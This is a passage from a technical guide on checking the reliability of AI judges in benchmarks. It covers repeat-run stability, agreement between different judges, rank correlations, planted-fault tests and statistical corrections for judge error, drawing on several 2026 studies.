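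If every rejected choice were replaced with a random image, the 4B judge's gain over all 300 prompts would rise from 0.039 to 0.057, but the 8B judge's gain would fall from 0.097 to 0.067. Even for the 4B judge, taking the image it picked most often in the three runs worked better than discarding choices. It gave a gain of 0.065 and an answer for every prompt.

Agreement with a second judge gave very different results depending on which second judge was used. SmolVLM2, a 2.2-billion-parameter model, did worse than random on its own and chose from the first two positions 93% of the time. The 4B judge's gain was −0.060 on the 59 prompts where the two agreed and 0.064 on the others. They probably often agreed because both favoured early positions, so keeping only the choices they agreed on would have kept the worse ones.

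Seo also used CLIP, an older model that measures how similar an image is to a text. CLIP scores each image separately, so order can't affect it. The 4B judge's gain was 0.099 where CLIP agreed with it and −0.018 where CLIP disagreed. A second judge is useful here if order doesn't affect it too. CLIP alone gained 0.069, more than the 4B judge did in the original order.

Filtering verdicts also changed the mix of prompts. The 4B judge's choices passed the filter on 17 of the 30 Canadian prompts but only 4 of the 30 Chinese ones. A benchmark that reported only stable choices would hardly test images of Chinese life.

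Seo planned the filters in advance but added the analysis of rejected prompts and the 8B judge after seeing the main results. The comparison shows that a filter can help a judge of one size and hurt a judge of another size built on the same model. It covers only two sizes of one model, so it doesn't show that large judges in general can do without reordering. Before adopting a filter, a builder should compare both the kept and the rejected verdicts with human ratings on a sample, and repeat the comparison whenever the judge changes.

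### Choosing a judge for its stability

In *L2-Bench*, Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) chose their judge partly because it gave identical verdicts on every repeat run. Their text-only benchmark has 1,000 tasks from English teaching, such as planning a lesson, and the judge decides whether a model's answer meets each of several criteria. To test stability, they ran four candidate judges, with four prompts each, three times on 76 criteria from five tasks.

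Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same verdict every time on all 76 criteria when it saw an expert's answer and returned a verdict without reasoning first. DeepSeek V3.2 did so on 94.7% with the same prompt. In a separate test against the majority verdicts of teachers and other practitioners, DeepSeek agreed on 91.1% of criteria and Claude on 90.2%. Edgell and colleagues chose Claude for its balance of human agreement, stability and cost.

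The stability test was too small to support strong conclusions. The difference between the two judges was four criteria, which could be chance. Even if the 76 criteria were independent, a judge that changes its verdict on nearly 4% of criteria on average would show no changes in this test about one time in twenty.

Repeatability also doesn't show whether another judge would reach the same conclusions. DeepSeek agreed with Claude's verdict on 92.3% of 326 criteria. (The main text also gives 92.3% as the chosen judge's agreement with people, but the appendix puts that figure at 90.2%.) But ranking 11 teaching skills by their pass rates under each judge gave a rank correlation of only 0.196, which is not distinguishable from zero.

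Edgell and colleagues explain that the pass rates were bunched near the maximum, so tiny differences changed the order. This fits the data, since with about 30 criteria per skill, each changed verdict moves a pass rate by more than 3 points, and the judges disagreed on about two criteria per skill. The low correlation concerns one model's skills, so it doesn't mean that the ranking of models would change. But the same problem arises when a benchmark's systems score close together, and 92% agreement between judges wouldn't be enough to settle their order.

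A VLM judge can give stable verdicts and still be nearly useless. In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave judges frames from a simple simulated world and asked whether a character had completed its task. The simulator supplied the correct answer. The judges saw the same frames twice, once combined into a single picture and once as separate images.

GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict in both formats every time, for a consistency score of 1.00, but it accepted only 6% of the successful attempts. GPT-4o scored only 0.71 for consistency, but with separate images it distinguished a successful attempt from a matching failure in 72% of pairs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.4. A builder who selected for consistency alone would therefore have chosen GPT-5.4, even though it rejected almost everything. The sample was probably small, since most of the reported rates are multiples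 of 1/18, but the difference between the two judges is very large.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, separated a judge's random variation from its sensitivity to wording. They gave 25 text-only judges 880 items covering four tasks, which were to check facts, rate the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, pick the more relevant passage and pick the better response. Each item came with two instructions that asked for the same thing in different words, and each judge saw both instructions twice. The cost of rewording is

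agreement between identical requests − agreement between the two wordings

Rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18 percentage points on coherence and by between 3 and 6 points on the other tasks. Much of the difference came from the five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high or low, the drop on coherence shrank to 7 points.

Llama 3 8B gave the same coherence ratings every time the request was identical, but changed a third of them when the request was reworded. A test that only repeated identical requests would have missed this. For one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, agreement was 63% for both identical and reworded requests, so rewording appeared to have no effect, but only because the ratings were already so noisy. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret the effect of rewording when a judge's ratings agree less than 90% of the time across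 identical requests.

Bellibatlu and colleagues' stability score never uses the correct answers, so a judge that is wrong about every item gets a perfect 1.0 if it makes the same mistakes under both wordings. They intended this, because they treat stability and correctness as separate questions. On coherence, a program that always answered "4" would be perfectly stable and would match the human rating for 34.8% of the summaries. The most accurate of the 25 judges, Claude Sonnet, matched 45.2% but changed its rating on 17% of summaries when the wording changed. Selecting for stability alone would therefore favour the program over Claude Sonnet.

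## Scoring again with a different judge

A judge can give the same scores every time it is run, even if no other model would give them. The most common way to check whether another model agrees is to have it score the same items with the same questions and instructions, then compare the results. This requires no new items or human ratings. Papers often report the comparison as a single correlation, but two judges can agree on one aspect of the results and disagree on another.

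### Levels, rankings and single verdicts

*Kendall's tau* takes every pair of systems and subtracts the share that the judges put in opposite orders from the share they put in the same order. A tau of 0.8 means that they agree on 90% of pairs. *Spearman's rho* is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks instead of scores, so one large change of rank lowers it more than several small ones. *Cohen's kappa* measures how often two judges give the same verdict on single items, after allowing for agreement by chance:

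kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges each pass 90% of images. They would agree on 82% of images even if their verdicts were unrelated, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17.

| Claim | What to compare |
|---|---|
| "A's posters convey 77% of the paper" | The two judges' average scores |
| "A is better than B" | The gap between A and B under each judge, and tau for all pairs |
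| "The ranking is about right" | Spearman's rho |
| "This image matches its prompt" | Cohen's kappa, or rho across single items if the judges give ratings |

Tau and rho ignore levels completely. If the second judge gave every system 20 points more, both would still be 1.

### Scores usually move and rankings mostly hold

*MiroEval* (MiroMind Team, 2026) compares 13 AI research assistants, which search the web and write reports. GPT models judge the reports, their factual accuracy and the research process. As a check, the team scored six of the assistants again with Gemini models as judges, using the 70 tasks that involve only text.

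| System | GPT judges | Gemini judges |
|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 77.5 | 90.7 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 76.7 | 89.9 |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | 75.5 | 89.8 |
| MiroThinker-1.7-mini | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro Deep Research | 69.9 | 86.4 |
| ChatGLM Agent | 65.8 | 82.7 |

Every score rose by 13 to 17 points and the order stayed the same, so tau is 1. In separate tests with four systems, rewording the GPT judges' instructions moved overall scores by at most 1.6 points, and repeat runs had a standard deviation of at most 0.6.

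The weaker systems gained more from the change of judge, and the gap between first and last shrank from 11.7 points to 8.0, although the MiroMind Team concludes that the change affects all systems similarly. The gap between OpenAI's system and MiroThinker-1.7 shrank from 1.2 points to 0.1, so another run could easily reverse their order. On the process score alone, the two changed places.

The check also left out the systems whose order was most in doubt. Kimi, Claude and MiniMax were within one point of each other under the GPT judges, and the Gemini judges scored none of them. The Gemini judges did not score the 30 tasks with images and documents either, so the result provides little evidence about how far the judges agree on visual material.

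Other evidence does support the broad ranking. Five volunteers ranked ten of the systems on five tasks, and their ranking had a rho of 0.95 with the benchmark's. (The reported tau is 0.91, but the published ranks differ on three of 45 pairs, which gives 0.87.)

*MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 video generators could follow a script with several shots, using Qwen3.8-27B as the judge. Doubao-Seed-2.1-lite, a model from another family, also scored the same 3,950 videos, and the two judges' rankings of the generators correlated with a rho of 0.996. Only Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro changed places, and they had been 0.04 points apart on a 100-point scale.

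However, only four of the benchmark's 11 measures come from the VLM judge, and they make up about 35% of the final score. Specialist programs supply most of the rest, such as the timing of cuts. The weakest systems often ignored the script's cuts and produced a single shot, which cost them many points whichever VLM was the judge. The overall ranking therefore couldn't have changed much. The four judged measures show more disagreement:

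| Measure | Rho between judges, single videos | Rho between judges, system averages |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the content | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Consistent backgrounds | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Consistent people and objects | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Physical plausibility | 0.26 | 0.82 |

Averaging over many videos cancels much of the disagreement about single ones. The 0.82 is somewhat reassuring for ranking generators on physical plausibility, but the two judges would produce very different lists of implausible videos. Part of the disagreement may come from the input, because the second judge received five frames per second instead of ten on every measure except the content questions.

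A total score can dilute the judge's part in other benchmarks too. *Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise someone from a face, voice or description and answer a question about them, or decline if that person isn't in the material supplied. A text-only judge marks the answers about people who are present. A program marks the rest, about half of the items, by looking for phrases that signal a refusal. MiniCPM-o 4.5 beats Gemini 3.6 Flash by 39.3% to 35.7% overall, but trails it by 41.7% to 60.1% on the items the judge marks. A new judge can change only the scores on those items, so a builder should calculate the correlation between judges there as well as for the total.

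### One swapped pair and a different conclusion

In *ReFigBench*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026) reran their judge and also replaced it with a different one. They had AI models redraw 1,000 figures from research papers as editable PowerPoint slides. Each model worked inside a *harness*, the software that lets it read files and run tools, and used one of two workflows, either writing code directly or following a specialised PowerPoint procedure. They tested ten combinations of model, harness and workflow.

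GPT-5.4 scored every slide out of 100 for its text, structure, layout, editability and visual detail, and repeated the scoring until it had three runs. No combination's average moved by more than 0.4 points between runs. Qwen3.6-27B also scored everything three times and gave averages 6.5 to 14.1 points higher. The two judges' rankings had a Spearman's rho of 0.988 and a Kendall's tau of 0.956, because only one nearly tied pair changed places.

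This looks slightly worse than the 0.996 for the video generators, but both values describe a single swap between neighbours. With n systems, one such swap gives

rho = 1 − 12 / (n × (n² − 1))

which is 0.996 for 14 systems, 0.988 for ten and only 0.8 for four. Rank correlations from benchmarks with different numbers of systems aren't directly comparable.

Fan and colleagues also wanted to rule out that GPT-5.4 was favouring GPT-5.5, which took the top four places. The second judge was a Qwen model, and no Qwen model was among the systems scored. It put the same four combinations on top, with an average lead over the other six of 11.5 points, compared with 9.8 under GPT-5.4. This is good evidence that favouritism does not explain the lead.

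The judges disagree more than the rankings show about the study's main comparison, which is whether the specialised workflow helps. The table gives the average score with the specialised workflow minus the score with direct coding.

| Model and harness | GPT-5.4 as judge | Qwen3.6-27B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | +3.4 | +5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 in Claude Code | −2.1 | −2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | −3.1 | −2.1 |
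| MiniMax-M3 in Claude Code | 0.0 | +4.6 |
| MiMo-v2.5 in Claude Code | −2.5 | 0.0 |

Averaged over the five rows, the specialised workflow loses 0.9 points with one judge and gains 1.2 with the other. For MiniMax-M3, a tie under the first judge becomes a clear advantage under the second. The ranking barely reflects this change, because no other combination scored between the two MiniMax results. A builder who wants to make a claim about a particular difference has to compare it under both judges.

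### Why a weaker judge can give higher scores

A weak judge usually lowers quiz scores because it misses content. When giving a rating, however, a judge often takes off points for the faults it finds, so one that overlooks faults gives a higher mark.

Suppose poster X has ten faults and poster Y has five, and each fault the judge notices costs three points out of 100. A strong judge that notices 80% of the faults gives X 76 and Y 88. A weak judge that notices 40% gives them 88 and 94, which raises both scores and halves the gap between them. With a checklist, a weak judge can raise or lower scores, depending on whether it tends to answer yes or no when unsure.

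The Gemini judges' higher scores and narrower gaps for research assistants fit this pattern, but nobody measured whether these judges detected fewer faults than the GPT judges. Qwen3.6-27B fits it less well, because it also gave higher scores than GPT-5.4, but the gap between the best and worst combinations grew from 16.6 to 21.7 points. Models may simply use a 100-point scale differently, so a higher or lower average doesn't show which judge is better.

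### What a high rank correlation can hide

With four systems, two unrelated rankings have a one in 24 chance of matching exactly and a one in six chance of reaching a rho of 0.8 or more. With six systems, as in the *MiroEval* check, the chance of an exact match falls to one in 720. But showing that two judges' rankings are related is a low bar, since almost any two competent models would prefer a finished poster to a half-empty one.

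Systems that differ widely keep their order under almost any judge. Suppose system A's items contain 90% of the content asked about and system B's contain 30%. A judge with a hit rate of 0.55 and a false-credit rate of 0.45 is barely better than a coin flip, but its expected scores are still 0.54 for A and 0.48 for B, so with enough questions it will rank A first.

A few weak systems can therefore produce a high correlation on their own. For example, ten systems might form two groups of five, with one group far better than the other. If two judges agree on the groups but order the systems within each group at random, rho will average 0.76. The judges would agree only by chance on which system is best, which is what most readers of a leaderboard want to know.

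A low correlation can mislead as well when scores are bunched together, as with the teaching skills in L2-Bench.

### Agreement between judges that people don't share

In *EnterpriseClawBench*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 852 tasks from employees' real requests to an AI assistant at a start-up. They tested 32 combinations of model and harness on a subset of 120 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the main judge, and it received documents such as slides and spreadsheets as images. GPT-5.4 scored the outputs again. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.918 over 1,853 text outputs and 0.866 over 1,428 visual ones.

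Zhong and colleagues then had people score 24 text outputs and 24 visual outputs. Sonnet's scores correlated with the human scores at rho = 0.790 on text and −0.259 on visual work. With only 24 visual outputs, the true correlation there could well be zero, but it is very unlikely to be strongly positive.

They didn't report how GPT-5.4 compared with people on these outputs, but its agreement with Sonnet limits how far its correlation with people could differ from Sonnet's. If the correlation of 0.866 between the two judges held for the same 24 visual outputs, GPT-5.4's correlation with people could be at most 0.26.

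Zhong and colleagues also suspect that the judges inflate scores for spreadsheets and presentations. The human scores don't support this for visual work in general, since people gave the 24 visual outputs an average of 0.666, higher than Sonnet's 0.492.

### Three VLM judges with the same blind spot

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* tested this problem more thoroughly, with five sets of verdicts on the same images. It compares training an image generator further with having a VLM pick the best of several images. For each of 398 prompts, InternVL3.5-8B picked one of 16 images from the original generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The competing image was a single random one from a version of the generator trained further with rewards from an object detector.

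The study's two automatic judges disagreed in its main test, which had been fixed in advance. One judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered separate questions about objects, counts, colours and positions. The other was a program that detected objects and then checked their number, colour and position. To settle the disagreement, three people labelled both images for every prompt without knowing which method had produced each one. Two of them then labelled a new random draw of images, following a plan written before the draw, and agreed on 130 of the 133 images they both labelled.

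The study later added Idefics3-8B, a VLM from a different family, and Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger version of the first VLM judge. In the table, a negative gap means the further-trained generator was right more often. The last two columns show how often each judge passed images that people had marked wrong.

| Judged by | Gap, first check | Gap, second check | Wrong picked images passed, second check | Wrong images from further-trained generator passed, second check |
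|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −5.5 | −6.5 | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.5 | +3.5 | 40.9% | 6.7% |
| Idefics3-8B | −3.8 | −0.8 | 35.7% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −1.5 | −0.8 | 35.7% | 7.9% |
| Object detector | −10.8 | −10.3 | 16.5% | 6.7% |

In the second check, a builder with only the three VLM judges would have concluded that the two methods were about equally good, although people saw a gap between them. None of the judges' scores showed this gap, even though the judges came from two families and differed fourfold in size. Each judge passed wrong images from the VLM picker several times as often as wrong images from the further-trained generator.

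The likely cause is the selection described earlier, which leaves the errors that VLMs overlook. The picker and Qwen3-VL-8B both contain a Qwen3 language model, so they might share weaknesses. Shared weaknesses can't be the whole explanation, because Idefics3-8B uses a different language model and was lenient too.

The error was largest for prompts that asked for one object in a certain position relative to another. On these 79 prompts, people put the further-trained generator ahead by 37 points in the first check and 39 in the second. Idefics3-8B's scores gave it a lead of 16.5 points both times, and Qwen3-VL-8B's scores gave it leads of 6 and 10.

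Qwen3-VL-8B normally passed an answer with a probability above 0.5. Raising this threshold to 0.82 didn't help, because the judge still passed 40.0% of the wrong picked images and 5.6% of the other wrong images.

Some of the differences in the table may be chance. For Idefics3-8B, the difference from people is clear only in the second check. But over both checks, Qwen3-VL-32B understated the gap by 4.9 points on average, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 8.7, and Qwen3-VL-8B understated it by 8.0.

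The choice of judge would have led to a more serious mistake with a larger picker. When a picker with 38 billion parameters chose the images in the second check, people found them 2.3 points behind the further-trained generator, a difference that could be due to chance. Qwen3-VL-8B put them 7.3 points ahead, with an interval of 3.5 to 11.3. The interval accounts for the limited number of prompts but not the judge's leniency towards one of the two methods.

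The object detector was biased in the other direction. In the second check, it passed 86.7% of the correct images from the further-trained generator but only 75.6% of the correct picked images. Most of this difference came from its colour checks. The detector that supplied the training rewards checked colours in the same way, so the training may have taught the generator to draw colours that such detectors recognise easily. Replacing the part that recognises colours with one from elsewhere reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

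Combining judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. The study's main rule counted an image as correct only if both the detector and Qwen3-VL-8B passed it, which gave a gap of −10.1 points in each check. Averaging the two judges' gaps would have given −5.2 and −3.4, closer to the human results, but only because their errors happened to go in opposite directions. Averaging the three VLM judges would have kept their shared error.

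Any benchmark can have this problem if one of its systems uses a VLM to choose or revise its own outputs. The study recommends a judge of a different kind from both the picker and the training reward, or a human check of the selected images. Checking random images may miss the error.

### How to run the check

1. Use at least three judges that differ in family and in strength. Where possible, add a different kind of program, such as an object detector or a text reader. Find out which models each system uses to pick or revise its items, or used as a reward in training, and avoid judges that resemble them.

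2. Keep the items, instructions, image resolution and number of frames the same, and have every judge score every item. Report the part of the score that depends on the judge separately from the total.

3. Give each judge's average score for every system, together with tau or rho. For a claim about a particular difference, such as the effect of a workflow, give that difference under each judge.

4. Put an interval on changes in rank. Draw a new sample of prompts or papers at random, with repeats, and keep all the questions about a paper together. Rank the systems under both judges on that sample and note how many places each system moves. After a thousand samples, the middle 95% of these values is the interval. If a system moves two places and its interval runs from zero to four, the change may come from the choice of prompts. These intervals leave out the judge-system interaction, which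 more prompts don't reduce.

5. Report close pairs separately. Before running the second judge, list the pairs whose gap under the first judge has an interval that includes zero. Then give the gap for each listed pair under every judge, and treat the pair as unresolved if the judges disagree.

*ReFigBench* shows why slides with close scores need to be scored again with a different judge. People compared pairs of slides redrawn from the same figure, and Fan and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.4 had given the preferred slide a higher average score over its three runs. It had done so 53% of the time when the two scores were less than 2 points apart, hardly better than chance, and 91% of the time when they were at least 10 points apart.

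## Checking the judge against people and known answers

Agreement between judges doesn't show that any of them is right, because they can share a weakness. The three VLM judges, for example, all passed too many of the wrong images that a VLM had picked. To find out whether a judge is right, a builder needs verdicts from outside the group.

The answers used to check a judge can come from people, who label a sample of the systems' outputs, or from items whose content the builder already knows, such as good images with a planted fault. Human labels cover the real items, but people disagree with one another and overlook things too. Planted faults leave little doubt about the right answer, and a builder can create thousands of them, but they may not resemble the faults that systems actually make.

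### Planting faults in good items

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tests four VLM judges with planted faults. Its benchmark, FOCUS, has 4,089 edited items, each with its original. Of these, 2,363 are generated images and 1,726 are written answers to questions about images. There are 40 kinds of edit, such as a changed colour, a misspelt shop sign or a shadow that points towards the light. People checked every edit and threw out the ones that were too obvious. They marked 992 of the 4,089 edits as harmless, meaning that a judge shouldn't lower an item's score for them. The other 3,097 are real faults.

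The table shows results for images. A judge "missed" a fault if its rating didn't change, if it didn't choose the original over the damaged image, or if it gave the damaged image full marks when it had the original as a reference.

| Format | Faults missed, range over four judges | Faults missed, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Harmless edits that made no difference, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall rating | 46–55% | 46% | 55% |
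| Ratings of separate aspects | 33–47% | 33% | 43% |
| Rating with the original as reference | 22–30% | 22% | 30% |
| Choice between the two images | 32–36% | 32% | 27% |
| Choice on separate aspects | 18–26% | 18% | 14% |

Khan and colleagues recommend having the judge choose between two items on each aspect separately, because judges missed the fewest faults in this format. But as the last column shows, Gemini rarely treated a harmlessly edited image as equal to the original in this format, so some of its correct choices may reflect a preference for unedited images rather than recognition of the fault.

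The overall ratings have a similar problem. Gemini's rating changed for 54% of the damaged images, but also for 45% of the harmless edits. Any change, even to a higher rating, counted as detecting the fault, so many of these changes may be noise. Gemini could have detected well under 54% of the faults.

People removed the obvious faults, so the miss rates apply to subtle ones, and a judge would probably catch more of the faults in ordinary items. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the instructions for the edits, which may have helped it as a judge.

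The judges did better on written answers, missing 32–44% of the faults when they gave one overall rating and 13–23% when they chose between two answers. Among the images, they had the most trouble with errors in physics and in cause and effect, and the least with scenes whose parts didn't fit together. Longer reasoning didn't consistently help.

A builder can use the same method to estimate a quiz judge's error rates. The builder takes a picture that contains a dog, makes a copy without the dog, and asks the judge about the dog in both. Over many such pairs, the share of originals that get credit estimates the hit rate, s, and the share of copies with the object removed that still get credit estimates the false-credit rate, f. The builder can also include some harmless edits to check that the judge isn't simply reacting to signs of editing.

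### Credit for details that the image contradicts

Judges can also prefer an answer for its detail when the image shows that the detail is wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that choose between two written answers to a question about an image. In one example, the question is what a park is called, and the image doesn't show the name. One answer is that the name isn't shown, while the other gives a name and describes it as inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model, when given the question directly, answered that the image didn't show the name.

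Seeing the image made little difference to how often the judges agreed with people. GPT-4o agreed with people's choices 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. None of the six judges gained more than 3 percentage points from the image on that dataset, and two did slightly worse with it.

Zou and colleagues then had GPT-4o mark which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image. People had preferred the more informative answer in 68% of pairs. As judges, GPT-4o was 59 percentage points more accurate on those pairs than on the rest, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 41 points more accurate. GPT-4o's gap and its overall accuracy together imply that it was right about 85% of the time when people preferred the more informative answer and about 26% of the time when they preferred the less informative one.

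Length accounts for some of this, since informative answers tend to be longer. After equalising the lengths, the gap for GPT-4o was still 45 points. That gap may be somewhat too large, because GPT-4o was also used to classify which answers were informative. Mistakes by the human labellers would widen every judge's gap, but are unlikely to explain differences this big.

This bias matters for any benchmark of captions or explanations, because a system can gain points by inventing details. A second judge might well give the same result, since all the judges tested had the same bias. Zou and colleagues reduced the bias by having the judge first use the image to write a corrected version of the answers, then compare both answers with it. This raised accuracy by up to 9.8%.

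### Taking the right answers from published papers

Computer vision papers often show the outputs of several methods side by side and state which is best on some criterion, such as sharpness. In *VisionQ*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used these statements to write 309 questions from 109 papers, which they put to 21 VLM judges. Each question shows two to four outputs without the methods' names and asks which is best on the stated criterion. The correct answer is the output the paper's authors called best, which always came from their own method or a variant of it.

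Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the authors' answer key most often, on 68.6% of questions, compared with 32.2% expected by chance. The weakest judge matched it on 39.8%. Within the Gemma 4 family, accuracy rose from 45% for the smallest model to 49% for the next and 57% for the largest. The images, questions and answer key were the same for each model, so the 12-point rise comes entirely from the judge.

Two people also answered 126 of the questions without seeing the authors' key. One agreed with the key on 58% and the other on 48%, though the second chose "cannot tell" on 30%. They picked the same output on 62 questions, but on 15 of those, about a quarter, their choice differed from the key.

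Gemini matched the key on 71% of these 126 questions, more than either person. A judge that disagrees with this key is therefore often not clearly wrong. The result doesn't establish that Gemini sees better than the two people, partly because they could decline to answer. The best evidence of real errors comes from the 47 questions on which both people agreed with the key. Gemini chose a different output on 19% of those, and the smallest Gemma model did so on 47%.

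On ten questions, none of the 21 judges agreed with the authors' key, and most of them, typically 17, chose the same other output. The two people had seen six of these questions, and on four at least one of them agreed with the judges. So when many judges agree on an answer that differs from the key, a builder should have people check the question before counting it as a shared error.

Vu and colleagues tested six of the judges with the options in different orders. The smallest Gemma model picked the same output in every order on only 20% of questions, and Gemini did so on 65%. Random picks would do so on 14%. Average accuracy still moved by less than 4 points, because changes from right to wrong roughly balanced changes from wrong to right.

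The judges kept 86–97% of their accuracy when the criterion was replaced with "Which output is better overall?", so a score labelled "sharpness" may mostly measure general preference. Their accuracy fell to about chance with blank images, which shows that they did use the pictures. For outputs that had a reference image, such as the original photograph, showing it raised the five larger judges' accuracy by 5 to 10 points but lowered the smallest judge's by 9 points.

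### Why two judges can agree more often than they are right

In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two judges with each other and one of them with people. They had 11 video generators continue scenes from a first frame, such as a box at the edge of a table. The frames come in nearly identical pairs with opposite outcomes, so the box should fall in one video and stay in the other. The two judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, then reported what each of the 6,600 videos showed, or that it was unclear.

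The two judges gave the same label to 85.8% of the videos. Luo and colleagues also labelled 600 of them by hand, and Gemini 3.6 Flash matched their labels on 79% of those.

If the 600 videos are typical, Gemini 3.6 Flash mislabels 21% of videos but disagrees with the other judge on only 14.2%. Even if it is wrong in every disagreement, both judges still give the same wrong label to 6.8% of videos. Comparing only the two judges would therefore miss at least about a third of its errors.

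The true share may be higher. Suppose both judges are right 79% of the time and there are only two possible labels. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 67% of videos and both be wrong on 4%. To agree on 86%, they would both have to be wrong on 14%. Two versions of the same model could easily share that many errors.

The judges' kappa of 0.85 may overstate their agreement within a single task, because it pools labels from 25 tasks. The pooled labels range from "fall" to "colored stroke", so the judges rarely agree by chance and kappa is almost as high as the raw agreement. A single task usually has only two outcomes and "unclear". If chance agreement within a task were 45%, the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.74.

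Luo and colleagues counted a video as correct only if both judges reported the right outcome, and they call the resulting scores conservative. The scores can't be higher than either judge would give alone, but they can be higher than people would give if both judges wrongly mark the same video correct. Their main finding doesn't depend on the scores being conservative. The best generator got both videos right in only 18.3% of pairs, but in 73.7% when the prompt stated the outcome. The judging rules differed slightly between the two tests, but the 73.7% result shows that the low scores didn't come from judges that rarely recognise a correct outcome.

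### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

With human labels or planted faults, a builder can estimate s and f and use them to correct the score. Solving the earlier formula for q, the share of the content that is really present, gives

q = (score − f) / (s − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. The table applies it to system A from the made-up example, whose posters contain 80% of the content.

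| Case | Score | s used | f used | Corrected score | Sampling error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong judge | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| Weak judge | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 2.5 |
| Weak judge that reads A badly, with its average s | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Weak judge that reads A badly, with its s for A | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 5.0 |

Correcting the scores gives the true value for both judges in the first two rows, but the result is less certain for the weak judge. Dividing by s − f multiplies the random error in the score by 1 / (s − f). With 100 independent questions, the 95% interval is about ±11 points for the strong judge and ±24 for the weak one, even if the builder knows s and f exactly.

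In the third row, the correction fails because the builder uses the weak judge's average hit rate of 0.70 instead of its hit rate of 0.50 for system A. A's corrected score is 0.40, half the true value. System B, which the judge reads normally, gets a correct 0.60. The correction therefore widens B's false lead from 8 points to 20.

The builder therefore has to estimate s and f separately for each system. Using the same two rates for all systems corrects the level of the scores and the size of the gaps between them, but it can't fix a wrong ranking. With the right rates for A, the correction gives 0.80, but with 100 questions the interval is about ±49 points, so improving the judge would help more than refining the formula.

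Errors in the estimated rates add further uncertainty. Suppose the builder estimates the weak judge's s of 0.70 from 50 questions about content that people have confirmed is present. The estimate could easily be off by 13 points, which would move A's corrected score by roughly 25 points. The same error in f would move the score by only about 6 points because A's posters contain most of the content, but f matters more for a poor system.

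The human labels should come from a random sample of each system's items, including both those the judge passed and those it failed. People should answer the same questions as the judge without seeing its verdicts or the systems' names. Having two people answer each question, with a third to settle disagreements, also shows how reliable the human labels are. If s or f differs between kinds of question, the sample needs the same mix of questions as the benchmark, or each kind needs its own correction.

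### Estimating the score and the error rates together

The usual correction estimates s and f first and then treats them as exact. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the two rates and the true score together. It takes a small set of items that both people and the judge have labelled and a much larger set that only the judge has labelled, then finds the three values that make all of these labels most likely.

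With few human labels, such a search can produce implausible error rates. The method therefore restricts each rate to a range based on the human labels. If people confirm that content is present in 20 cases and the judge gives credit in 16 of them, s has to lie between about 0.67 and 0.87, a 75% range that narrows as the number of labels grows.

In tests with text-only judges of toxic comments and unsafe replies, the restriction reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence, with separate error rates for each group, reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels. However, the restriction biases the result if the range excludes the true rate. In the paper's analysis of rates fixed at slightly wrong values, this bias remains no matter how much data the builder adds.

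The builder of an image benchmark could use the same approach by treating each system as its own group, but this requires human labels for every system. Shen and colleagues give a formula for how much the judge adds to those labels in large samples when the error rates have to be estimated from them too. Unlimited verdicts from the judge reduce the variance of the human-only estimate by a share equal to ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels.

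For system A in the made-up example, ρ² is 0.51 for the strong judge and 0.11 for the weak one. Adding unlimited verdicts from the strong judge to 100 human labels is about as useful as having 204 human labels. With the weak judge, it is about as useful as having 112. A weak judge can score thousands of posters for very little money and still add little to the human labels.

### How far off a single rating can be

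The correction above works for verdicts of right or wrong. For ratings, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues calculated how wide an interval around a judge's rating must be to contain the human rating 90% of the time (*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, 2026). They used *conformal prediction*, a method that sets the width from the judge's past errors. In the simplest version, researchers compare the judge's ratings with human ratings on a set of items, find the error that 90% of the judge's ratings stay within, and extend the interval that far above and below each new rating. The paper's main version also uses the probability the judge gives to each possible rating, so the width can vary from item to item.

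They tested three judges on 5,717 answers to questions about images. People had rated each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives average widths for LLaVA-Critic, an open model built for judging. The last row comes from Polaris, a separate set of 8,726 image captions.

| Material | Width of interval | Share of the distance from 1 to 5 | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics (AesBench) | 2.08 | 52% | 0.40 |
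| Everyday photographs (COCO) | 2.43 | 61% | 0.36 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 3.08 | 77% | 0.51 |
| Mathematics with figures (MathVista) | 3.37 | 84% | 0.38 |
| Infographics (InfographicsVQA) | 3.50 | 88% | 0.41 |
| Captions (Polaris) | 0.68 | 17% | 0.91 |

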